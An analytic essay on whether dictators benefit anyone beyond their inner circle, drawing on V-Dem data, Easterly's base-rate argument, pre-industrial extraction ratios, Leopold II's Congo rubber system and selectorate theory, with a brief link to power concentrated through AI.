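# Who benefits from dictatorship: the historical record, and what it suggests about powerful AI controlled by a few

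## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Autocracy, or dictatorship, is rule by a person or group that the population cannot remove through free and fair elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It put 74% of the world's population, about 6 billion people, in the autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Some 46% of the world's population live in electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair. Another 28% live in closed autocracies such as China and Saudi Arabia, where no multiparty election decides who rules.

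These figures depend on how one separates autocracies from democracies. Nord and colleagues say the true number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105, because some countries are close to the dividing line. The share of people living in autocracies also depends heavily on how India is classified. Our World in Data, a site that publishes long-run statistics, includes India's 1.4 billion people among those who have lost democratic rights on V-Dem's measure. Counting India as a democracy lowers the share to about 57%.

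People have long disagreed about who gains from this kind of rule. One side holds that rulers with concentrated power mostly serve themselves, their families and their associates, and that few of them leave the wider population better off. The other side points to the benevolent autocrat, an unelected ruler who uses power mainly to improve the population's lives. The economists Easterly and Pennings note that much of the debate centres on a few famous men who presided over fast growth, such as Deng Xiaoping in China, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Paul Kagame in Rwanda. Their defenders count it as an advantage that nobody could stop them. The columnist Thomas Friedman, quoted in Easterly's *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), wrote that a single ruling party can "just impose" policies that are necessary but politically difficult, if reasonably enlightened people lead it.

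### The terms

A block of flats can illustrate the terms. The building is an autocracy if the tenants cannot vote the manager out. The autocracy is personalist if the manager decides everything alone or with a couple of friends, and institutionalised if a board of owners can overrule or replace the manager. The manager's inner circle consists of family, close associates and supporters whom the manager pays directly, such as a brother with the repair contract and a guard who keeps angry tenants out of the office. A rent-free flat for the brother is a private good, because only he enjoys it. A working light in the stairwell is a public good, because it serves every tenant, including those who detest the manager.

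In a country, the private goods are cash, contracts, licences and posts, while the public goods are public health, roads and impartial courts. In an institutionalised autocracy, the body that can restrain the ruler is usually a party, an army or a legislature. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) classes Zaire under Mobutu Sese Seko and Iraq under Saddam Hussein as personalist, and Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party and Singapore under the People's Action Party as institutionalised. A regime can move from one type towards the other under a single ruler. According to the paper, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have both spent recent years dismantling the checks on their power.

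Who gains from an autocracy depends on what kind it is, because a ruler has to keep some supporters loyal and can choose how to pay them. Political scientists call the smallest group of supporters sufficient to keep the ruler in power the winning coalition. Blattman and colleagues set out the familiar argument that a ruler with a narrow base will favour payments aimed at that base over public goods. A ruler can afford to pay off a few hundred people individually but not several million, so as the base grows, a road or a clinic becomes the cheaper way to buy support.

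### A strong form and a weak form

The strong version of the claim is that almost no dictator benefits anyone outside the inner circle. The weaker version is that other people benefit only when the ruler needs them to pay taxes, fight, work or not revolt.

The evidence may well support one of these two forms but not the other. For example, a ruler might build schools because factories need workers who can read, and want factories because they pay for the army. A dozen rulers like that would refute the strong form, but each would be a textbook case of the weak one.

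The weak form raises a question about rulers' motives. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) considers two explanations for why some autocracies grow very fast and others collapse. Autocrats may differ in how much they care about the population, or nearly all of them may pursue their own interest, which in some places happens to coincide with growth. To separate these explanations, the paper also looks at outcomes such as health and education, which an enlightened ruler would want for their own sake and a selfish one might neglect. It concludes that self-interest is the likelier source of the fast growth, and it quotes the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who wrote in 1998: "I do not know whether a genuinely benevolent regime has ever existed". The two explanations can't be separated perfectly, though, since a selfish ruler who needs skilled workers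 will also pay for schools.

The weak form says that people benefit only if the ruler needs them, so a ruler who could have done without the population but was generous to it anyway would count against it. Millemaci and colleagues report an objection by James Robinson that some autocrats with a large personal stake in their economies nevertheless presided over economic ruin. This is a serious problem for the view that self-interest reliably produces good government, but it does not contradict the weak form, which allows a ruler to need people and still mistreat them.

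Whenever a dictator turns out to have helped people, a defender of the weak form can look afterwards for a need that explains it, and will probably find one. A fair test therefore has to measure need separately from benefit, for instance by the share of revenue that comes from taxing people's work, the number of soldiers the ruler must recruit, or the seriousness of a threat from abroad. The weak form then makes a testable prediction that benefits to the population should shrink when the need shrinks.

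That prediction also connects the history of dictatorship with artificial intelligence. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after people, since healthier and happier people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose this reason. The strong form oddly implies instead that the subjects of an ordinary dictator would have little to lose from automation, because they already get almost nothing.

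### Three meanings of "benefit"

The claim that a population benefited from a ruler can mean that people became better off than before, that they became better off than they would have been under another government, or that they received a fair share of the gains. A ruler can pass one of these tests and fail the others.

Suppose a country called Velland has a million people, each living on $1,000 a year. A general seizes power, and his inner circle has 1,000 people. Twenty years later, national income has doubled. A different government would have achieved slower growth but shared the gains evenly. Population and prices stay the same throughout.

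| Yearly income per person | Before the general | After 20 years of the general | After 20 years of the other government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 999,000 people outside the inner circle | $1,000 | $1,200 | $1,500 |
| The 1,000 people inside it | $1,000 | about $801,000 | $1,500 |
| National average | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The general passes the before-and-after test, because ordinary people have a fifth more than they did, and his supporters can truthfully say so. He fails the comparison with the other government, under which the same people would have had $300 more. He also fails the test of fair shares, because national income rose by $1 billion a year and about 80% of the increase went to one person in a thousand.

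International statistics would include only the bottom row of the table. In that row, the general's economy grows by about 3.5% a year, against 2% under the alternative, so anyone who compared growth rates would conclude that Velland was better off under him. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the mistake is a general one, because the claim is about who gets the income, and growth in average income measures only the change in the total.

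The before-and-after test is too easy to pass when medicine and machinery are spreading to most countries, whoever governs them. It is too hard to pass in a world slump. A ruler who held losses to 10% when any other government would have lost 20% would fail the test despite having done well by the population.

Comparing a dictator with another government comes closest to what people mean when they ask whether he was good for a country. It is also the hardest comparison to make, because nobody observes what the other government would have done. The answer also depends on which alternative is chosen. If the realistic alternative in Velland had been a civil war that left everyone on $700, the general would pass easily. His defenders will tend to compare him with the civil war, and his critics with the well-run democracy. Researchers make do with comparing the country to similar ones nearby or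 to itself before the ruler arrived, or with measuring what happens to growth when a ruler suddenly dies.

Data alone can't show whether shares are fair, because that also takes a judgement about what fairness means. People who disagree about that may still agree that Velland's split is unfair, since hardly any standard would give four fifths of the gains to a thousand people, but milder cases are harder to settle.

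### Why famous names prove little

Arguments about dictators usually rely on individual examples. So many autocracies have failed, and enough have succeeded, that one can assemble case studies "at will to support either side", as Millemaci and colleagues remark. The NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* makes the same point: "for every Lee Kuan Yew, there is a Jean-Bédel Bokassa". Bokassa was the soldier who crowned himself emperor of the Central African Republic.

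Easterly uses a simple count to show how the names mislead. He took developing countries from 1960 to 2008 and called a country a big success if income per person grew by more than 4% a year. Nine of the ten big successes were autocracies. But his sample held 89 autocracies, of which 70 fell in the middle and ten were big failures, with incomes that shrank by more than 0.5% a year. A country choosing a form of government should therefore look at the share of autocracies that were big successes, about 10%, rather than the share of big successes that were autocracies, 90%.

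Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning one of these probabilities into the other, accounts for the gap. About 9.8% of all the countries were big successes and about 87% were autocracies, so

P(success | autocracy) = P(autocracy | success) × P(success) / P(autocracy) = 0.90 × 0.098 / 0.87 ≈ 0.10.

Learning that a country is an autocracy therefore raises its estimated chance of success only from 9.8% to about 10.1%. Because 87% of the countries are autocracies, ten countries picked at random would also include about nine autocracies, so a list of prosperous autocracies is no evidence that autocracy is good for growth. The failures don't show that autocracy is bad for growth either. All ten were autocracies, but a random draw would have included eight or nine, and Easterly set the cut-off for failure so that there would be ten failures.

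People also hear far more about the successes. Easterly counted New York Times articles over the same period and found an average of 41,952 for each big success among the autocracies, against 5,705 for each big failure. China inflates the first figure, since any newspaper would cover it heavily, but there are still about four times as many articles on the successes when countries like China are given less weight. Readers who judge autocracies by the examples that come to mind will therefore overestimate how often they succeed.

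Even where a country did flourish, the ruler may not be the reason. Easterly draws on experiments in which people gave leaders credit for results they could not have caused. In one, experimenters gave two groups a coordination problem and randomly named a leader in each. The groups' results differed because one group was larger, but observers attributed the difference to good leadership. American voters do something similar when they blame the governor of an oil-producing state for a fall in the price of oil.

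Growth may also have begun before the ruler took power. Rizio and Skali, in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (2019), found that growth under apparently successful autocrats did not differ significantly from growth in the same countries before them. Choosing dates that favor the ruler makes it even easier to give him too much credit. Easterly notes that Chile under Augusto Pinochet earned the title of "growth miracle" twice, for 1977 to 1981 and for 1984 to 1989, when income per person grew about 6% a year. A financial crisis and a severe contraction separated the two periods. A writer can therefore make Pinochet's economic record look good by starting in 1984 or bad by stopping in 1983.

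An autocracy reports its own statistics, and its critics may have no safe way to dispute them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite records of how bright countries are at night. Light rises with economic activity, and governments can't easily fake it. The same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and from this difference Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. In an example from the summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over twenty years, this would turn a real gain of 49% into a reported gain of 70%.

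The estimate assumes that, after adjusting for other differences between countries, light tracks output in the same way under both kinds of government. It is also an average, so it can't show whether a particular ruler exaggerated. But the pattern looks more like exaggeration than honest error, because Martinez found a larger gap where governments had more to gain from exaggerating or faced weaker constraints on doing it. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, he added that the exaggeration appears in public investment and government consumption, but not in figures that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade. Spending on the roads and clinics expected of a benevolent autocrat would be recorded under public investment and government consumption.

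## Greek tyrants and pre-industrial kingdoms

Greek writers had made a version of this claim by the end of the fifth century BC. Their word "tyrant" at first meant a man who had seized sole power in a free city, whether or not he abused it. Thucydides wrote in *History of the Peloponnesian War* that the tyrants of mainland Greece looked only to their own comfort and their families' advancement. He said they therefore made safety the main aim of their policy and achieved nothing great. He made an exception for Sicily, where tyrants became very powerful.

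Thucydides was explaining why the Greek cities had achieved so little together in earlier centuries. He used greatness to mean large undertakings, especially wars. A city's farmers may well have preferred a tyrant who stayed at home. His remark is about rulers' motives and is little evidence of whether their subjects were worse off.

In *Politics*, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and whose interest they serve. A single ruler is a king if he rules for the common good and a tyrant if he rules for his own. By the same test, rule by a few is an aristocracy or an oligarchy, and rule by the many is a constitutional government or a democracy. Aristotle counted democracy among the bad forms because he thought the poor ran it for themselves.

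Under these definitions every tyrant serves himself, because a sole ruler who served the public would be a king. The claim can be tested only by asking how many sole rulers are tyrants. Aristotle thought that new kingships no longer arose, because people had become too equal to willingly accept one man as king. A man who came to rule alone therefore did so by force or fraud. Aristotle also thought that a tyrant attends to the public interest only where it serves his private ends. This is close to the weak form of the claim, and it allows that a tyrant may do his city some good.

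### Two ways to stay in power

Aristotle described two opposite methods by which tyrants survive. The traditional one is to humble their subjects, make them distrust one another and leave them unable to act. The tyrant kills outstanding citizens, bans clubs and shared meals, sends out spies and starts quarrels between friends. He also keeps people poor, so that they must work all day and have no time to conspire. Aristotle thought the pyramids of Egypt served this purpose, and he reported that Dionysius of Syracuse taxed his subjects so heavily that they handed over all their property within five years.

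The other method is for the tyrant to behave like a king, or at least seem to, while keeping enough force to rule people who don't want him. He gives an account of what he collects and spends, taxes only for public purposes and improves the city. He hands out honours himself and leaves punishments to officials and courts. Aristotle recommended all this because it keeps the tyrant in power. Even spending money on the public serves the tyrant, since if he leaves a hoard at home when he travels, he has to worry about the men guarding it.

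*Aristotle on the Preservation of Tyranny* (2021) argues that Aristotle gave two methods for preserving a tyranny because one can exist with or without its subjects' consent. If so, the second method is more than a disguise for the first. But people may consent to a ruler who mostly serves himself, so their consent doesn't show that he governs for their sake.

Xenophon had already given similar advice in *Hiero*, an imaginary conversation set around 474 BC between the tyrant Hiero of Syracuse and the poet Simonides. Simonides supposes that tyrants enjoy life more than other people, but Hiero replies that fear spoils everything. He says he hires his guards like harvest workers, and they could earn more in a moment by killing him than in years of protecting him. He can't resign, because he could never repay everyone he has robbed or serve all the prison terms he has imposed. He concludes that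 a tyrant has more to gain from hanging himself than anyone else does.

Simonides tells Hiero to spend his own money on the city and to enrich his friends, because he will grow rich and powerful along with them. The dialogue ends before Hiero says whether he will take the advice. According to Aristotle, the historical Hiero sent eavesdroppers to places where people met.

Both writers saw that a tyrant can seek safety through spies and mercenaries or through good government, so we can't predict how he will treat people from his need for safety alone. His choice also depends on which method demands less of him, and a man with as many enemies as Hiero may find it too late to switch.

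### Peisistratus of Athens

Peisistratus, who ruled Athens in the sixth century BC, is an early counterexample to the strong form of the claim. The main account of his policies is *The Athenian Constitution*, written about two centuries after the events by Aristotle or perhaps one of his pupils. Peisistratus wounded himself, blamed his political rivals and persuaded the people to give him a bodyguard, which he used to seize power. His opponents drove him out twice. He died of natural causes 33 years after his first coup, having ruled for 19 of those years and spent the rest in exile.

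As ruler, Peisistratus lent money to poor farmers, sent judges around the countryside and travelled out himself to settle disputes. He also took a tenth of what the land produced, though Thucydides put the family's tax at a twentieth, so even the rate is uncertain. In one story, Peisistratus asked a man digging stony ground what he got out of it. The man, not recognising him, answered that he got aches and pains, and that Peisistratus ought to take his tenth of those too. Peisistratus exempted him from tax.

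Aristotle thought Peisistratus made the loans partly out of self-interest. They kept the poor scattered across the countryside instead of gathered in the city, and busy farmers had little time for politics. Better farming also brought in more tax. If a loan raised a farmer's harvest from 100 bushels to 150, a 10% tax would bring Peisistratus 15 bushels a year instead of 10, and the farmer would keep 135 instead of 90. The judges also helped keep farmers out of the city by letting them settle disputes at home.

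Farmers well outside the inner circle gained from this, which the strong form can't easily explain. The weak form can, because Peisistratus needed their harvests and wanted them out of the city. Athenians later remembered his rule as a golden age, but nobody has income figures for it or knows how the farmers would have done under a different government.

His sons Hippias and Hipparchus inherited his power. In 514 BC Harmodius and Aristogeiton killed Hipparchus, after a member of the ruling family publicly insulted Harmodius's sister. Hippias responded with executions and banishments, and ruled much more harshly until a Spartan army expelled him in 510. He presumably needed the farmers' taxes as much as his father had. But he now feared conspiracy, and no institution could hold him to his father's policies.

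### How much an elite could take

Stories about tyrants rarely include figures. In *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (2011), Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson estimated inequality in 28 pre-industrial societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. They then compared each estimate with the highest level of inequality that society could have sustained.

An elite can take only the income that people don't need to survive, because if it took everything, it would soon have nobody left to work for it. Suppose a kingdom has a million people who each need $300 a year, and its average income is $600. Total income is $600 million. The people have to keep $300 million, and the court can take the other $300 million, which is the surplus.

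The paper measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. If the court is tiny and everyone else is equally poor, the Gini coefficient is simply the court's share of total income. When average income is *a* times subsistence, it can therefore reach at most

maximum Gini = (a − 1) / a.

In the kingdom above, a = 2 and the maximum is 1/2, or 0.5. If average income rose to $3,000, a would be 10 and the maximum would be 9/10, or 0.9. If a = 1, the maximum is 0 because there is nothing to take. Milanovic and colleagues call the curve of these maximums the inequality possibility frontier. The exact size of the elite hardly matters. If the elite is a share *e* of the population, the formula is multiplied by (1 − e), so an elite of one person in a thousand lowers the kingdom's maximum only from 0.5 to 0.4995.

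Growth therefore lets an elite become much richer without leaving anyone else better off. At a = 10, the people of the kingdom could still live on $300 each while the court took $2.7 billion. But the formula gives only an upper limit on what the court could take, and doesn't show whether rulers with that much to spare would share it.

The extraction ratio is a society's actual Gini coefficient divided by this maximum. If a tiny elite took 75% of the surplus and everyone else shared the rest equally, the ratio would be 75%. Real societies also have landowners, merchants and craftsmen in between, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the elite's share of the surplus. The table shows some of the estimates, with ratios calculated from unrounded figures.

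| Society | Average income as a multiple of subsistence | Estimated Gini | Maximum Gini | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 75% |
| Byzantium, 1000 | 1.8 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 94% |
| England and Wales, 1290 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 69% |
| Holland, 1732 | 6.8 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 72% |
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 113% |
| England and Wales, 1759 | 5.9 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 55% |
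| New Spain (mainly Mexico), about 1790 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 106% |
| China, 1880 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 55% |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 48% |

Rome had a lower Gini coefficient than England and Wales in 1759, but it was so poor that it could not have been much more unequal, whereas England and Wales could have been. The extraction ratio captures this difference by dividing a society's Gini by the highest Gini its average income would allow. Across the pre-industrial sample, the average Gini was 0.46, against 0.41 in the modern countries on roughly the same territory, but the average extraction ratio was 77%, against 44% today.

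On average, pre-industrial elites took about a quarter less than the maximum. Milanovic and colleagues mention the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing as reasons an elite might not take everything. Both reasons fit the weak form of the claim, but the ratio would be the same if some rulers had held back out of kindness.

### How reliable the estimates are

Almost none of these societies surveyed household incomes. For 18 of the 28, the paper relies on social tables, which list a society's classes with an estimated size and average income for each. Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, for example, lists 31 classes, from paupers to lords. The other estimates come mostly from tax records and from censuses of occupations. The level of detail ranges from three classes each for China and New Spain to incomes for almost 10,000 households in the Florentine census of 1427.

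A social table leaves out differences within each class. The paper therefore calculates one Gini ignoring those differences and another assuming they are as large as possible without anyone in a lower class earning more than someone in a higher one. The table above shows the second. The two are usually close, but for Mughal India the first is 0.39 and the second is 0.49.

The assumed subsistence level matters more. Milanovic and colleagues set it at $300 a year in 1990 prices. The economic historian Angus Maddison used $400, which covers somewhat more than bare physical needs. With average Roman income at $633, Maddison's figure would lower Rome's maximum Gini from 0.53 to 0.37 and raise its extraction ratio from 75% to about 107%. The ratio for England and Wales in 1759 would rise only from 55% to 59%. Rankings among the poorest societies are therefore weak evidence, but the broad contrast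 with today's richer countries is much more reliable.

Ratios above 100% should be impossible if subsistence is the minimum. They may come from errors in the data, or some people may have lived below subsistence for a time by borrowing and selling what they owned. In Mughal India and New Spain, some may also have died of hunger and forced labour. An earlier version of the paper, *Ancient Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2008), calls the income measures "fragile".

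The Gini coefficient is also weak evidence for the claim about dictators, because it measures inequality across the whole population and the claim is about a small group at the top. *Ancient Inequality* estimates that the richest 1% received 16% of income in Rome and 31% in Byzantium, although the two empires had nearly the same Gini. Across the pre-industrial societies, the income share of the top 1% was almost unrelated to overall inequality.

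In China too, a low Gini may hide large gains at the top. *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China*, which covers 202 BC to 1912, finds that peasants' wages stayed close to subsistence throughout. Officials' pay rose relative to peasants' and later fell back, peaking at about 18 times a peasant's wage on the paper's fitted curve. Peasants' pay did not rise with productivity, and the emperor, aristocrats and officials took at least some of the gains.

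The ratios don't correspond closely to forms of government either. Holland in 1732 belonged to a republic, yet its ratio was close to that of imperial Rome. China under an emperor had the same ratio as England and Wales under a king and Parliament. Since none of the 28 societies had universal suffrage, the sample can't show how much less the elite would have taken under a democratic government.

Foreign rule is more clearly associated with extraction. *Ancient Inequality* found that colonies had Gini coefficients about 0.13 higher than other societies with similar incomes, urbanisation and population density. Their extraction ratios were 14 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on whether the calculation adjusted for population density. Foreign elites may have been strong enough to take more than local ones could, or they may have chosen to colonise places that already had a large surplus.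 Comparing different countries can't fully separate these explanations. Comparing how the same ruler treated people at home and in a colony would be a cleaner test.

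## Leopold II in Belgium and in the Congo

From 1885 to 1908, Leopold II ruled two countries at once. In Belgium, where he had been king since 1865, he shared power with an elected parliament. The Congo Free State, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was his personal property, and he answered to almost nobody there. He never visited it. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the ruler's character, religion and upbringing were the same in both places.

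Leopold was an active king in Belgium and twice got rid of cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he had to work with parliament. Early in his reign, only 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873, and a large programme of public works followed in 1886. An 1889 law banned the employment of children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day. In 1893, after a general strike, all adult men got the vote, with extra votes for those who were richer or better educated.

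Bueno de Mesquita gives Leopold too much credit for all this. He lists compulsory primary schooling among the king's reforms, but Belgium introduced it in 1914, five years after Leopold died. He also argues that Leopold's reign strengthened economic growth, citing an equation for Belgium's fuel consumption. But in the equation as printed, fuel use grew by about 2% a year under Leopold and about 4% a year in the other years between 1830 and 1991. Belgians did become freer and better protected under Leopold, but ministers, parliament and strikers may deserve more of the credit than the king.

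### The rubber system

European governments let Leopold have the Congo after he promised to end the slave trade there and keep the territory open to traders of every nationality. Running the territory was expensive. In 1891 and 1892 he declared that all land and raw materials belonged to the state, and he granted private companies concessions, each giving a company the sole right to collect rubber and other forest products in a large area. The invention of the pneumatic tyre had just raised the demand for rubber. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the two largest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise, operated from 1892 to 1906.

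A company first set up a collection post with one or two European agents, who earned more if they delivered more rubber. The agents counted the men in the surrounding villages and set quotas, which they treated as a tax. Each man had to bring in about 4 kg of dried rubber every two weeks, and the villages also had to feed the post. The rubber came from wild vines, which became harder to find as men used up the nearest ones. In one area men spent about 10 days of every 14 in the forest.

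Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 sentries with simpler guns lived in the villages. The companies usually recruited them from other parts of the Congo, so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. If a man missed his quota, sentries could whip, imprison or kill him, or hold his family hostage until he delivered the rubber. They punished chiefs too, and in July 1902, 44 chiefs were in prison around a single post. To prevent soldiers from wasting ammunition, their superiors demanded a human hand for every bullet used. If villagers resisted, the sentries could call in the Force Publique, the Free State's army.

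Leopold held a majority stake in both companies, and the state collected another 2% of their profits. He also kept a separate part of the Congo as his private land. The other shareholders and the agents shared in the gains, and Leopold spent some of his money on grand buildings in Belgium. Almost nothing went back to the Congo. According to Bueno de Mesquita, the territory imported little except weapons for the Force Publique, and Leopold's government built roads only where they helped get rubber to market. The campaigner Edmund Morel concluded from this lopsided trade that the rubber came from slave labour. The rubber vines were nearly exhausted by 1905, and the companies left in 1906. International pressure forced Leopold to hand the Congo to the Belgian state in 1908.

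### How many people died

The death toll most often given is 10 million, but writers use the figure for different things. Lowes and Montero first give it as the number of people who died between 1880 and 1920, about half the population, and later as the number killed by the brutality of rubber collection. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as 10 million may have been killed to make Leopold and his associates rich. The period from 1880 to 1920 starts five years before the Free State was founded and ends twelve years after it was abolished, and many of the deaths came from famine and sleeping sickness. Some of those people would have died anyway, but the rubber system made both famine and disease worse, because men had no time to farm, sentries took livestock and hungry people fell ill more easily.

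Published estimates of the population loss range from about 1 million to about 15 million. They vary because nobody counted the Congo's whole population until the 1920s, so historians have to guess how many people lived there at the start and what share disappeared. If there were 20 million people and half disappeared, the loss was 10 million, but if there were 12 million and a sixth disappeared, it was 2 million. The loss also includes people who fled and children who were never born, so it isn't the same as the number of deaths.

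### The former concessions today

Lowes and Montero used the borders of Abir and Anversoise to measure the lasting damage. Most of the interior was uncharted in 1892, so the contracts defined the concessions by river basins. Villages just inside a border were therefore probably much like villages just outside it. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump in an outcome at a border. In simplified form, it estimates

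outcome = a + γ × inside + trend with distance from the border + effects of age and sex,

where "inside" is 1 for people in a former concession and 0 for everyone else. The jump at the border is γ.

The data on outcomes come from household surveys in 2007 and 2014, which covered 85 places within 100 km of the borders. People just inside the former concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, and the average in the area was 5.1 years. Their literacy rate was 15 percentage points lower, and they had about a quarter less household wealth. Their children were about 9 percentile points lower in height for their age. These estimates are fairly imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for schooling runs from about 0.15 to 2.6 fewer years.

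Rainfall, terrain and suitability for malaria did not change abruptly at the borders, and the gaps were larger than those at the edges of most other river basins in the country. Migration is harder to rule out. If the most capable people fled the concessions, their departure accounts for part of the gap. Lowes and Montero have no data on migration in the rubber years, but they calculate that it could explain the whole difference only if a great many capable people had left.

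They also surveyed 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the Anversoise concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs inside the former concession were 35 percentage points less likely to be elected than those outside it, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had killed or replaced chiefs who wouldn't enforce the quotas, and in some places the replacements founded ruling families. People whose families came from the concession were also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on each other when they couldn't rely on their chiefs.

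Leopold, the Belgian state and Mobutu Sese Seko in turn ruled both sides of these borders, so the gaps measure the effect of the concessions, not the whole effect of Leopold's rule or of colonialism. If villages outside the concessions also suffered under Leopold, the gaps understate the total damage his rule did.

The rubber system also shows how little protection people get from a ruler's need for their work, a result that the weak form of the claim allows for. Leopold could get no rubber without the villagers, but they needed no training to collect it, and armed outsiders could force them to. The companies also had little reason to plan for the future, since the vines were running out and rubber plantations abroad would soon compete with them. Peisistratus benefited from lending money to Athenian farmers because he wanted a good harvest every year, whereas Leopold could get rubber from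 people who were hungry, unpaid and terrified.

### Selectorate theory

Bueno de Mesquita uses selectorate theory to explain the contrast. He, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It assumes that all rulers want to stay in power and, after that, to control as much money as possible. Rulers behave differently because some need many more supporters than others.

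Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend. He can divide it among his winning coalition, the supporters he can't do without, or he can buy a public good, such as clean water, that is worth $500 to every resident. If he needs 1,000 supporters, cash gives each of them $100,000, so they will want the cash. If he needs a million, cash gives each of them only $100, so they will prefer the water. For a coalition of *W* people, the two options are equally good when

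$100,000,000 / W = $500, or W = 200,000.

The ruler pays his essential supporters cash if there are fewer than 200,000 of them, and supplies the water if there are more. In a country of 5 million people, the water is worth $2.5 billion to the residents, 25 times what it costs. A ruler with 1,000 essential supporters will still choose cash, because the other residents can't remove him.

Real rulers provide both private rewards and public goods, and the theory predicts that the share of public goods rises as the coalition grows. Leopold depended in the Congo on a small number of hired men, whom he rewarded with commissions, while in Belgium he depended on governments that needed voters' support.

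### Why a small coalition can be loyal and cheap

The selectorate is everyone who could in principle join the winning coalition. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) count every citizen where all adults can vote, even in rigged elections, but only a small part of the population in a monarchy or military junta. A ruler does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, because his supporters then know that he or a rival could easily replace them.

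Suppose a rival tries to win over the ruler's 1,000 supporters. He offers them the whole $100 million in his first year, or $100,000 each. Once he is secure, he chooses 1,000 supporters at random from the selectorate, and pays them as much as the old ruler did. A supporter who looks ten years ahead and earns *x* a year will get 10*x* by staying loyal. If he defects, he gets $100,000 at once, and then has a chance of *W*/*S* of keeping his place for the other nine years, where *S* is the size of the selectorate. He stays loyal if

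10x ≥ 100,000 + 9x × (W/S).

| Size of the selectorate | Chance that a defector keeps his place | Lowest yearly pay that keeps a supporter loyal | What the ruler can keep each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about $10,000 | about $90 million |
| 2,000 | 50% | about $18,200 | about $82 million |
| 1,000 | 100% | $100,000 | nothing |

A supporter whom almost anyone could replace will stay loyal for a tenth of what a rival offers, because the rival might replace him too. If the rival has nobody else to choose from, defecting carries no risk, and the ruler has to match the rival's offer every year. Making supporters easy to replace is one reason for a dictator to let everyone vote in a rigged election or join the ruling party.

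The theory doesn't predict what a ruler will do with the money he keeps. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew, spent theirs on the public. He thinks Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro also wanted to help the poor but had bad ideas about how. Most of the others, in his view, looted the state.

Parts of Leopold's record fit the theory poorly. Most of the Belgian workers who benefited from the reforms of 1873 to 1889 could not vote, so Leopold's governments did not need their votes. Fear of unrest may explain the reforms better. A later version of the theory allows for this, since it holds that rulers who lack the resources to crush a revolt or buy off the rebels take more people into the coalition. The general strike before the reform of 1893 fits that version well.

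The theory also treats supporters as people the ruler must reward, and Bueno de Mesquita writes that the men of the Force Publique became fabulously wealthy. But he quotes a missionary's report of a soldier who said of his superiors, "They kill us if we don't bring the rubber." The officers may have grown rich, but at least some of the men who did the killing obeyed out of fear.

### Tests of the theory

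*The Logic of Political Survival* tested the theory by comparing countries. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or some other feature of democracy produces the benefits. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in how the book separated the two. An ordinary regression estimates the effect of coalition size only from the variation that it doesn't share with democracy. The book first removed from its democracy measure all the variation shared with coalition size, then controlled only for what was left. This gave coalition size all the credit for the shared variation, exactly as if the book had never controlled for democracy.

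Clarke and Stone corrected the mistake and recalculated 70 of the book's results. Coalition size was no longer statistically significant in 28 of them, and in another five it had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. For example, the book had estimated that people live almost 13.5 years longer in countries with the largest coalitions than in those with the smallest. Clarke and Stone found that this was more than four times too high, which leaves a gap of about three years.

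In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their book's method, but not the conclusion that the theory had failed. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. A larger coalition had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

The two sides disagree about what to control for. Clarke and Stone control for democracy as a whole, although the usual measures of democracy and coalition size draw on much of the same information. Morrow and colleagues treat coalition size as one part of democracy and control only for the rest. Their approach makes sense if a large coalition is part of what makes a country democratic, but it also makes benefits more likely to be attributed to coalition size. The measure of coalition size is also crude, with only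 five possible values. None of this is evidence in favor of autocracy, since Clarke and Stone attribute the benefits to democracy. But it weakens the case for expecting an autocrat with a broader coalition to treat people better than one with a narrow coalition.

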